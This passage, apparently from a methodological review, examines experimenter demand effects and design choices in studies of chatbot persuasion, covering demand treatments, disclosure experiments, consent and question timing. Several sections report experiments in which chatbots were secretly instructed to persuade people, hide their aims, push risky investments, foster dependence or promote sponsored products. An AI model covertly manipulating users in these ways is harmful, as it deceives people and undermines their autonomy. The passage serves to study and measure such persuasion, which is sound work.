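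The bounds are 12 points apart, the sum of the 7-point gap between instructions in the treated group and the 5-point gap in the control group. Each gap shows how far answers move in response to direct requests, which limits how far demand could have moved them in the ordinary study. Actual demand may have been smaller, because someone who would happily oblige a direct request may not have thought about the researcher in the ordinary study. The figures in the table are consistent with no demand, which would make the true effect 12 points, and with three points of demand in the treated group and none in the control group, which would make it 9.

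A researcher who wants a single estimate can compare groups that received the same instruction, so that both are under equal pressure and its effect cancels out. In the example, this gives 58 − 48 = 10 under the negative instruction and 65 − 53 = 12 under the positive one. The effect cancels out fully only if the instruction leaves everyone equally sure of what the researcher wants and both groups respond equally to that belief. When the instruction is fully convincing but the groups respond differently, de Quidt and colleagues suggest averaging the two estimates, which here gives 11.

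These calculations concern only the wish to please the researcher. A participant who agrees out of courtesy to the chatbot, or hides a view that their friends would despise, may do so whichever instruction they receive. The quantity a can therefore still differ from the average private attitude.

### How far people bend

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants on 11 standard economics tasks. In one task, the dictator game, a person decides how much of a dollar to give to a stranger. In others, participants invested in a risky project, reported coin flips that nobody could verify, or pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes.

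The researchers used two wordings. The strong one was "You will do us a favor if you", followed by a request such as to give more, or less, than one normally would. The weak one was "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will", followed by a statement that they would do more, or less, than they normally would. The weak wording avoids deception because the researchers do expect the positive version to produce higher answers and the negative version to produce lower ones.

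The gap between the positive and negative instructions differed considerably between wordings. The 2017 working paper gave rounded ranges, which the published version made more precise:

| Wording | Gap in the working paper | Gap in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ("do us a favor") | About 0.25 to 1 SD | 0.23 to 1.06 SD, averaging 0.6 |
| Weak ("we expect") | About 0.1 to 0.3 SD | Close to 0 up to 0.29 SD, averaging 0.13 |

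The figures in the working paper and the published version agree, but the emphasis differs. The working paper reports "significant potential for bias", based on responses to the strong wording, while the published abstract describes typical demand effects as "probably modest", based on responses to the weak wording. Which conclusion applies to a given study depends on how clearly the study already signals what the researcher wants.

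In the key-pressing task, paying people a cent per 100 points raised their effort by 0.69 SD. With the weak instructions, the effect lies between 0.67 and 0.75 SD, and with the strong ones, between 0.23 and 1.21 SD. Pay increased effort in both cases, but the size of the increase is much less certain with the strong instructions.

Earlier experiments with the dictator game provide some evidence on whether the weak wording is strong enough. They varied participants' anonymity or, in Sierra Leone, whether a white foreigner was present. These variations changed giving by about 21% on average, compared with a difference of 17% between the weak instructions and 42% between the strong ones. The bounding assumption requires the instruction to have a larger effect than the study's own cues, and on this comparison the weak wording fell slightly short, though De Quidt and colleagues find the result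 encouraging. The comparison is rough, since anonymity can affect generosity for reasons unrelated to the researcher.

People who do the opposite of what the researcher asks also threaten the method, because their upper and lower bounds are reversed. In one experiment, 999 people did a task normally and then repeated it with a strong instruction. About 65% changed their behavior in the requested direction, 30% did not change it and only 5% did the opposite. Defiance could be more common in a political study, where an instruction to agree more with a disputed policy may look like partisanship, so researchers using the method there should measure defiance again.

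The evidence is mixed on whether people adjust their responses to suit the researcher more when rating attitudes than when making decisions about money. They might, because changing a rating loses them no money. In the tasks where de Quidt and colleagues compared real with hypothetical money, people adjusted their responses about equally. In the key-pressing task, however, the strong instructions had about 3.5 times as large an effect on unpaid workers as on those earning a bonus.

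In a more recent study, participants changed their answers less to suit the researcher. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could reverse a well-known result by using the strong wording to push two groups in opposite directions. Their participants were 236 undergraduates and larger samples from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, websites where people take studies for pay. In the online samples, a request in one direction moved answers by only 0.08 to 0.15 SD. The strong wording never eliminated or reversed a directional effect. For instance, among the undergraduates, matching people's donations to a food bank raised the amount it received by $8.62 in the pooled data, and still by $6.20 when the researchers pushed against that result.

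However, in one task where the expected difference was zero, opposing requests produced a statistically significant difference in both online samples. Large samples make even small shifts significant, so demand effects are most dangerous in AI persuasion research when a very large study reports a very small effect.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

Most of these tasks involved money. For political attitudes, the main evidence comes from *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), which repeated five published designs in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read an article about a white supremacist group's planned rally, and some versions emphasised free speech. Another tested whether people are less willing to support attacking a country if it is a democracy. The other three concerned welfare recipients, partisan news sources and job applicants'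 names.

Mummolo and Peterson randomly varied what participants knew about the study's purpose. Some received a hint, some read the hypothesis in full, and some read a hypothesis predicting the opposite result. They then compared the treatment effect between informed and uninformed participants. If informed participants wanted to help the researchers, the effect should have shifted toward the result they had read about. On average it did not, whichever result that was.

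In later surveys, some participants could also earn a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus increased the effect of describing a country as a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in the welfare experiment by five points, a borderline result. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. MTurk workers can evidently change their answers to support a hypothesis when someone pays them to, but most participants did not do so merely because they knew the hypothesis.

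People who guess the hypothesis without help could still inflate the effect in an ordinary study. Comparing guessers with non-guessers in the same experiment would raise the interpretation problem described earlier, so Mummolo and Peterson identified people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment and looked at their answers in the next. The treatment effect was six percentage points larger among the guessers, a difference that chance could explain. Even if demand caused the whole difference, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21. When the researchers subtracted those three points from each of 40 effects in earlier survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

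Gaurav Sood offers a less comforting explanation in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention*, a post on a statistics blog. Many participants had apparently not taken in a statement of the hypothesis that they had read minutes before. About a third of uninformed participants could pick the right hypothesis from a list. Telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys, and mostly by less than 10 in the Qualtrics samples. If the statement informs an extra 15% of participants and each of them shifts their answer by 10 points, the average moves by 1.5 points, which is easy to miss, whereas it could move by the full 10 if everyone understood the study's purpose.

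Mummolo and Peterson also think inattention probably hinders demand effects. Their result is still good evidence about ordinary online surveys, where people are just as inattentive, but weaker evidence about settings that hold people's attention.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, address part of this objection. They preregistered three experiments, recording their plans in advance, and recruited 2,254 people through Prolific. One experiment used the dictator game, one a moral dilemma, and one an intervention on attitudes towards groups. Information about the hypothesis significantly changed what participants believed was being tested, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. The experiment on group attitudes is the closest to a persuasion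 study.

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence as a whole and conclude that the likely impact of demand effects is limited and that "good design is normally sufficient to address demand concerns". They had already reached this conclusion in a 2024 handbook chapter, before most of the large experiments with AI persuaders.

### Whether the reassurance carries over to chatbots

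A search of preprints found no AI persuasion study that randomised a demand treatment, although one may exist. The closest match, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), varied whether its 1,500 participants learned of the chatbot's persuasive intent. That disclosure doesn't tell participants which result the researchers want. For now, the argument for applying the reassuring results to chatbots depends on how similar the studies behind those results are to chatbot studies, and they differ in several ways.

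Winichakul and colleagues note that most published economics experiments mask the hypothesis, for instance by using neutral language or showing each participant only one version of the task. They also make decisions anonymous and attach money to them. Vesterlund suggests in an earlier working paper that these habits probably help explain why researchers have found such small demand effects. A typical AI persuasion study keeps answers anonymous but has few of the other protections. The chatbot openly takes a side, and no money depends on the rating that follows.

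People may ignore the researcher's wishes even when they know them, as the Prolific participants seem to have done. But complying is much easier in a persuasion study. To help confirm the free-speech hypothesis, someone who read the plain version of the article would have to realise that another version existed and then express less support for the rally. In a persuasion study, participants can easily tell which direction the researcher wants, and they only have to move the slider slightly to help. Most participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also had several conversations, which gave them more chances to learn the pattern.

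Conversation with a chatbot removes another protection against demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson expected little demand in online surveys partly because participants never interact with a researcher. In laboratory studies, the main source of demand was subtle cues from the staff. A persuasive chatbot, however, answers objections, can ask whether a point was convincing, and may draw out a polite "fair enough" that the participant then feels obliged to match in the rating. It also keeps people engaged for far longer than a single sentence about a hypothesis does, so inattention offers less protection. The control chat doesn't create this pressure, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove its effect on the ratings.

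Inflation may also be smaller because participants may know which view the chatbot is arguing for without knowing what the researcher hopes to find. A team studying the dangers of AI might seem to hope that people will resist, and a participant who wanted to help would then stand firm. Orne's suspicion about very obvious cues also suggests less inflation. Demand effects in these studies could therefore be larger than in ordinary surveys and still partly cancel out, because participants differ in what they think would help.

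Existing results indicate how large an effect demand could explain. On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, the shifts that Winichakul and colleagues produced online with an explicit request would be 2 to 4 points. If chatbot studies create no more demand than that, demand could account for all of a 2- or 3-point effect, but not for most of the 13-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the 0.6 SD average from the earlier strong instructions would be 15 points on the same scale. That figure is a pessimistic ceiling because it measures the full gap between opposite requests, but it shows why a direct test would be worthwhile.

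### Using a demand treatment after a persuasive chat

A researcher who uses the weak wording for such a test could get a misleading result. De Quidt and colleagues model participants as combining two signals about what the researcher wants, one from the study's cues and one from the instruction. In this model, the bounds on an average answer hold only if participants find the instruction at least as informative as the cues. They probably do in an ordinary survey, but after 15 minutes of one-sided argument, they may not believe a sentence stating that the researchers expect lower agreement.

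Let a participant's belief about the researcher's wishes run from −1, certain that a low answer is wanted, to 1, certain that a high one is. Suppose the persuasive chat leaves people at 0.9 and the control chat leaves them at 0. The instruction on its own would take them to 0.5 or −0.5. Under the model's version of Bayes' rule, a person who has had the persuasive chat and then reads the negative instruction ends up at

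(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.73

This person still believes that the researcher wants a high answer. Now suppose that complete certainty shifts an answer by 10 points, and that the chatbot persuaded nobody, so that everyone would answer 50 if they ignored the researcher. The averages would be:

| | Negative instruction | No instruction | Positive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 57.3 | 59 | 59.7 |
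| Control chat | 45 | 50 | 55 |

The true effect is zero, but the study would report an effect of 9 points, with bounds from 2.3 to 14.7 that exclude zero. The chat had already pushed the treated group's answers almost as far as they would go, so they differ by only 2.4 points between instructions, compared with 10 in the control group. This makes the treated group look resistant to demand when it isn't.

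With a more convincing instruction, one that would take people to 0.95 on its own, the bounds now include the truth but rule out very little, running from about −13 to 19. Comparing groups that both received the positive instruction works much better here, giving an effect of about half a point. When one direction is already obvious, making it obvious to the control group as well may be the most useful demand treatment. The comparison still assumes that both groups respond equally to the same belief. People the chatbot has really persuaded may have less left to fake, and the comparison would then understate the effect.

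Several choices make such a test easier to interpret:

- Give the instruction after the conversation, just before the final rating. People who see it earlier may argue less or read differently, which could change how far the chatbot really persuades them.
- Use a weak and a strong wording if the sample allows. State which attitude the instruction refers to, and use the same statement in the control group.
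- Ask afterwards which result participants think the researchers wanted. If people who saw the negative instruction still say "more agreement", the bounds are unreliable.
- Plan for a larger sample. With an SD of 25 and 500 people in each of the six cells, each bound has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the study needs 3,000 participants.

De Quidt and colleagues also got similar results in their games with a version that needs fewer participants, in which the same people repeat a task with an instruction added. In a persuasion study, participants would have to answer the same question a third time, and their wish to stay consistent could hide some of the demand effect. A team testing many chatbots or issues could instead give the instructions to separate groups for only a few of them, including at least one where the measured effect is small enough for demand to explain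 it.

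## Varying what participants know about the persuader

A demand treatment changes what participants believe the researcher wants. Participants in a persuasion study also form beliefs about whether they are talking to a machine and whether the chatbot is trying to change their minds. These beliefs are separate from their beliefs about the researcher, so someone may guess that the study is about persuasion and still think the chatbot is a neutral assistant.

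Researchers have varied what people know about the persuader, from showing them the chatbot's instructions to hiding the persuasion for two months. Hiding a persuasion attempt may reduce misreporting, because people who don't realise that anyone is trying to persuade them have less reason to answer out of politeness or stubbornness. But it can also change their private attitudes, because knowing about the attempt affects how people listen.

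### Showing participants the chatbot's instructions

The most direct test of disclosure is *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The survey introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal.

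The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants randomly received different information about it:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label stating that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

These are changes from before to after the conversation, because the study had no control chat on an unrelated subject. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. Neither point affects the comparison between groups.

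The AI label made no practical difference, probably because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by about 6.8 points, plus or minus 2.4. Participants in that group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. A banner repeated the warning throughout the chat.

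The shift was half as large with the card. If participants were simply giving the answer the chatbot was promoting, the card should have increased the shift, because it made clear which answer that was.

The drop could still be due to participants wanting to please the researchers, because a prominent warning suggests that the researchers expect people to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were studying whether disclosure reduces persuasion, so any participant who inferred this was right.

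### What a smaller shift can mean

Even if nobody was thinking about the researchers, a fall from about 13 points to about 6 has at least three possible explanations. The totals in this table are rounded from the experiment, and the way they divide is invented:

| Explanation | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People listen more critically | 13 private change, 0 misreporting | 6 private change, 0 misreporting |
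| People are persuaded but won't admit it | 13 private change, 0 misreporting | 13 private change, −7 misreporting |
| People stop being polite to the chatbot | 6 private change, 7 misreporting | 6 private change, 0 misreporting |

If disclosure made people listen more critically, it protected them. If they were persuaded but would not admit it to a machine instructed to change their opinion, disclosure only hid the persuasion. And if people who saw no instructions inflated their ratings out of courtesy, about half of the effect measured without disclosure was not persuasion.

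Participants who saw the instructions reported that they argued back more in their heads, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated the chatbot five points colder on a scale from 0 to 100. But they answered these questions after giving their final attitude, and a person who wants to look unmoved may also claim to have found flaws in the arguments. Colder feelings toward the chatbot are compatible with all three explanations.

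Transcripts provide somewhat better evidence, because they record what people did before the final rating. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced belief change by 28% compared with a blank screen. It also cut the share of firm believers who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%.

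DiGiuseppe and Robison then had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative. People who had seen the strongest message wrote more, argued more, and showed little sign of disengaging. Arguing takes effort, so it is more convincing evidence of resistance than a questionnaire answer. But participants were still arguing in front of the chatbot and the researchers, and the message gave them a partisan reason to be seen disagreeing, so it may have increased misreporting along with real resistance.

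Changing the timing of the disclosure would help separate the explanations. Some participants could see the card before the conversation, and others just before the final rating. A late card can't change how people read the arguments, but it can make them less polite to the chatbot or less willing to admit that it persuaded them. If the shift stays at 13 points with the late card, the early card most likely reduced it by making people read more critically. If the late card also cuts the shift to 6 points, researchers should suspect misreporting, though some people may sincerely discount an argument once they learn where it came from.

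### Warning people about AI in general

The card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, so the result can't show which of these disclosures mattered. Participants may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot was supposed to deceive them.

A much vaguer warning has a similar effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively, but the warning did not state that this particular chatbot would do so. This general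 warning and a more specific version together reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

The effect sounds less dramatic in points than as a percentage. The general warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and 3.2 in the other. Unwarned participants had moved by about 8 points on average, with a very wide margin of error. Because the chatbot argued against whichever side a participant started on, part of that movement may have been the usual drift back from extreme first answers. A warning presumably doesn't reduce this drift, so the warning may have reduced the persuasion itself by more than 48%.

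Orchinik and Rand's results include three clues about misreporting:

- **Trust in AI.** A participant who took the warning as a hint about the answers the researchers wanted would probably have marked AI down generally. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 more than it did without a warning, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This is modest evidence against demand.
- **The specific warning.** Some participants in the second experiment also learned which answer the chatbot would argue for. If people were mainly refusing to admit that it had persuaded them, this might have made them more stubborn. The specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, about the same as the general one, but both estimates have margins of error above 3 points, so this is a weak test.
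- **A donation.** Participants in the housing experiment chose which of two organisations should receive $100. Misreporting is less attractive when it sends money to the wrong cause. But the main outcome averages this choice with four ratings, so the warning could have reduced the average without affecting the donation.

### When people think the persuader is human

If courtesy inflates ratings, and people are more courteous to humans than to machines, participants should report larger shifts when they believe a person is arguing with them. Testing this usually requires deception, because nearly everyone recognises a chatbot. Researchers have run such tests several times, with conflicting results.

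In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief that they held. The researchers described it to participants as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the description had no detectable effect on either drop. Some participants in the "expert" group doubted the description, however. When later writing about their partner, 45% of that group referred to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of that group, but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had not changed their mind.

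In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), describing the conversation partner as an AI increased persuasion. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a language model wrote the replies in every case. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further towards its position, apparently because they saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinions.

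Participants who don't defend their view against a chatbot may come to hold it less firmly, which would make AI more persuasive even if no one agreed out of politeness. But a participant who thinks arguing is pointless may also go along with the chatbot in the final rating without being persuaded. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a lack of objections in the transcript as a sign of agreement. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes related experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing argument when the researchers attributed it to AI, though people can be willing to hear the other side without adopting its view.

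*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Participants from Britain and the United States who were sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines debated a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Relative to a control chat about the fire service, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they believed they were talking to a person. Participants also regarded the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom.

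That difference looks like courtesy, which the cover story may have encouraged. The supposed partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and people may be generous to someone who seems to be practising. But they may equally have listened more openly to someone they considered neutral. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and had no comparable reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. If doubters are harder to persuade in general, excluding them makes the human label look more effective than it was. Ballot and colleagues found no difference between excluded and retained participants in initial belief, age or education, but they did not measure gullibility.

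Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally and because people have become warier of AI. But changing the persuader's apparent identity affects how expert and neutral it seems, as well as any wish participants have to be polite to it. A more precise test of courtesy would keep the persuader the same and tell half the participants that the chatbot will receive their final rating and reply to it, and the other half that it will not. If the first group reports more agreement, the difference is due to courtesy towards the chatbot. This test needs no deception, because the researchers can actually send the first group's ratings to the chatbot.

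### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest experiment on concealment so far is Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

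Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size and earlier answers explained half the variation in later ones, the margin of error would be roughly 0.06 SD. The covert effect could then be zero or nearly three times the estimate, but would still be far smaller than the overt effect.

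It is tempting to conclude that nine-tenths of the overt effect was demand. Participants in the overt conversation could easily tell what the chatbot wanted, while those in the covert group had no reason to connect a policy question with weeks of ordinary chatbot use. But the two groups also differed in other ways that could produce the gap:

- **Exposure.** The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up. If that happened to one participant in ten, and each of them moved by the full 0.36 SD, the average for the whole group would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly the observed result.
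- **Attention.** A person who asks for help with a budget and receives a passing remark about taxes may barely notice it. The overt conversation was about the policy from beginning to end.
- **Content.** A chatbot that has to remain inconspicuous can't put forward ten arguments in a row or keep returning to an objection.
- **Timing.** The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use and so was probably fresh in people's minds at the final survey. Covert remarks from the early weeks had longer to fade.

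The disclosure experiments make it even less likely that demand effects alone explain the results. When people learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, their reported attitudes usually shift less. The obvious aim of the overt conversation may therefore have reduced its effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into overtly persuasive conversations. This argument is about how often people would encounter such persuasion, so it would hold even if the full 21-percentage-point effect reflected sincere attitude change.

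Researchers could use the existing groups to learn part of what they need, namely how much covert arguments moved the people who received them. The covert chatbot waited for the policy to come up, so they could compare people who raised it with that chatbot and people who raised it with the unmodified one. The comparison is fair only if it counts just the first mention, because the covert chatbot's replies could affect whether the topic came up again.

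Isolating the effect of awareness requires another group. Its members would have one focused conversation about the policy with a chatbot that appeared to be a neutral assistant. They might ask it to explain the policy for a writing task. The conversation would take place at the same point in the study as the overt one, and the chatbot would use the same arguments in replies of the same length.

| Group | Exposure to the arguments | Chatbot's aim |
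|---|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks | Only when the topic comes up | Hidden |
| Proposed group | One focused conversation | Hidden |
| Overt | One focused conversation | Plain |

If the proposed group also moved by about 0.36 SD, awareness would make no overall difference, and the eight-week chatbot's weak effect would come from exposure, attention, content or timing. If the proposed group moved by only 0.05 SD, awareness would account for most of the gap, and demand would become a serious possibility.

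Even then, the comparison would measure the total effect of awareness. Awareness can make people both more obliging and more resistant, and these effects could cancel out. To see how much of the difference comes from misreporting, the researchers would need to ask about the policy again in a setting where participants don't associate the question with the chatbot, such as a disguised follow-up.

### Smaller covert studies

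Other experiments have found larger effects from short, focused conversations with chatbots that had hidden aims. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings and four with a neutral one.

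When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings barely changed for the scenarios that participants discussed with the neutral chatbot.

These shifts are difficult to interpret because the chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Ordinary drift towards the middle would therefore look like persuasion in both directions. The neutral conversations are a poor check for drift because their average rating started near the middle, so upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses rule drift out. Choosing the direction of argument at random would have avoided the problem.

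The study also provides little evidence that the persuasion was covert in practice. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the persuasion. But a person can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought each chatbot was trying to achieve. This question should come after the last attitude question so that it does not make participants suspicious before they answer.

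A hidden aim can also become obvious during the conversation. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot argued for higher or lower defence spending without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. Conservatives who talked to the version arguing for cuts were more likely to derail the conversation or reject its framing. Some participants apparently recognised, without being warned, that the chatbot was taking a side.

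*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied everyday advice, where people may be less alert. Each of 1,035 participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some groups the model had a hidden incentive, such as to encourage risky investments or make a lonely person depend on AI. A benevolent version of the incentive was to promote the person's wellbeing. Other groups had no hidden incentive. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation.

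To reduce compliance, Shen and colleagues asked unrelated questions at the start to obscure the study's focus, and afterwards had participants describe what had influenced their thinking. These steps probably help only a little, since participants still answer the same question twice and can justify a polite rating with the chatbot's own arguments.

The study's main measure was the size of each person's change in belief, regardless of direction. That suits its purpose of testing whether software can predict belief change, but it counts someone who moved away from the chatbot's aim the same as someone who moved towards it. Existing methods for detecting manipulation in a transcript did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, so evaluators can't use a high manipulation score in place of measuring participants' beliefs.

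Hiding the aim also works when the outcome is a choice. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an eBook to receive, using either a search engine or an AI agent. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they were no better on average than the others, so a preference for them is evidence of steering. Participants also had no position to agree with, so they had little opportunity to please anyone.

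### Consent and debriefing

Hiding the whole experiment would be the most natural way to study covert persuasion, but people can't consent to a study they don't know about. Unidentified researchers did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. They used undisclosed AI accounts to debate with the forum's users, and halted the experiment after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the comments, which moderators later released. The users had no reason to please a researcher because they didn't know they were being studied.

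Concealing the chatbot's aim from people who know that they are in a study is easier to defend, though it still creates duties at each stage:

1. **Before the study, obtain consent that is as informed as the design allows.** Participants should know that they will talk to a chatbot, what data the researchers will keep and that some information must wait until the end. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had already told Prolific that they would accept deception. This respects participants' wishes, but it may attract people who are unusually relaxed about deception or unusually quick to suspect it.
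2. **Withhold information in preference to lying.** A chatbot can begin with arguments without claiming to be neutral. Where a cover story is necessary, participants should have a way out of it. Ballot and colleagues instructed their supposed human to admit to being an AI if anyone asked.
3. **Choose a subject on which a temporary change will do little harm.** An independent ethics committee should review that choice, but its approval doesn't remove every risk. Even for an approved study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* lists temporary attitude change, distress when people learn of the bias, and the danger of making hidden persuasion seem normal.
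4. **Explain everything afterwards.** The debriefing should reveal the chatbot's aim, the direction in which it argued and any false claims it made. This applies even after a disclosure experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explained all three versions at the end and repeated that the chatbot had instructions to persuade.
5. **Let people withdraw their data.** Ballot and colleagues offered this to everyone. Researchers should report how many people withdraw from each group, since embarrassment about having been persuaded may affect this choice too.

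Participants need more protection in a study lasting weeks than in a single conversation. People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, so consent has to cover which messages the researchers will read, and participants need an easy way to stop. Debriefing is also harder to time, because explaining the study early reveals the purpose of any later survey, and waiting leaves people misled for longer. Researchers should agree on the longest acceptable delay with the ethics committee before recruiting, and should also debrief participants who drop out.

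## Choosing when and how to repeat the question

Researchers have to decide when to ask participants for their opinion, whatever participants know about the chatbot's aim. The standard design asks just before the conversation and again just after it. Researchers could instead ask only afterwards, or ask the first question days earlier in a separate survey. They could also ask the final question weeks later, in a survey that participants may or may not connect with the original study. These choices affect the precision of the result and participants' reasons to misreport.

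### What a first rating adds

A first rating makes the estimate more precise because people usually differ from one another far more than a conversation changes them. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two ratings, including the first one in the regression multiplies the margin of error by √(1 − ρ²).

This table assumes 1,000 participants in two equal groups and an SD of 25. The correlations are invented, but a rating from several days earlier will usually predict the final rating less well than a more recent one would.

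| When the researcher asks | Correlation between ratings | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the conversation | None available | ±3.1 |
| Several days before, and after | 0.6 | ±2.5 |
| Just before, and after | 0.8 | ±1.9 |

If researchers asked the question only afterwards, they would need about 2,800 participants to match the last row. They also need a first rating if the chatbot is to argue against whatever the participant believes.

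Asking the question beforehand reveals the topic and gives participants a number that they may later repeat to look consistent or move away from to look open-minded. Asking only afterwards removes that number, but participants can still claim to agree out of politeness.

### Does the first question distort the result?

Many political scientists long avoided first ratings because of these worries. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested the worries in six studies that compared repeated questions with the usual single question at the end. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeating the question made the estimates much more precise. Many researchers switched to repeated questions because of the article.

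A much larger test, reported in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), found a modest distortion. It covered six known experiments with 13,163 American adults. In one, some participants learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget before stating whether they supported it. Each person took part in all six experiments but answered only once in two of them, chosen at random. Treatment effects were on average 20% smaller when people answered twice (95% confidence interval 12% to 28%). Answering twice also typically cut standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, by about half.

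Consistency with earlier answers is a plausible cause of the shrinkage, although many participants seem to have forgotten what they had said. Half of those whose answers changed reported that their opinion had stayed the same. The shrinkage was 54% among people who correctly reported whether and how their answer had changed, and 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive because the treatment affected who answered the recall question correctly.

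Putting more questions between the two ratings did not help. Effects were slightly smaller when the ratings were further apart, but most participants finished the survey in five to ten minutes, so the result can't show what happens when the first rating comes days earlier.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because a precise estimate that is slightly too small is often closer to the true value than an unbiased but noisy one. In their simulations of a true effect of 0.2 SD, with about 400 participants, the single-question design missed the true value by 0.079 SD on average and the repeated design missed it by 0.052 SD. With about 1,600 participants, the two designs' average errors were nearly equal.

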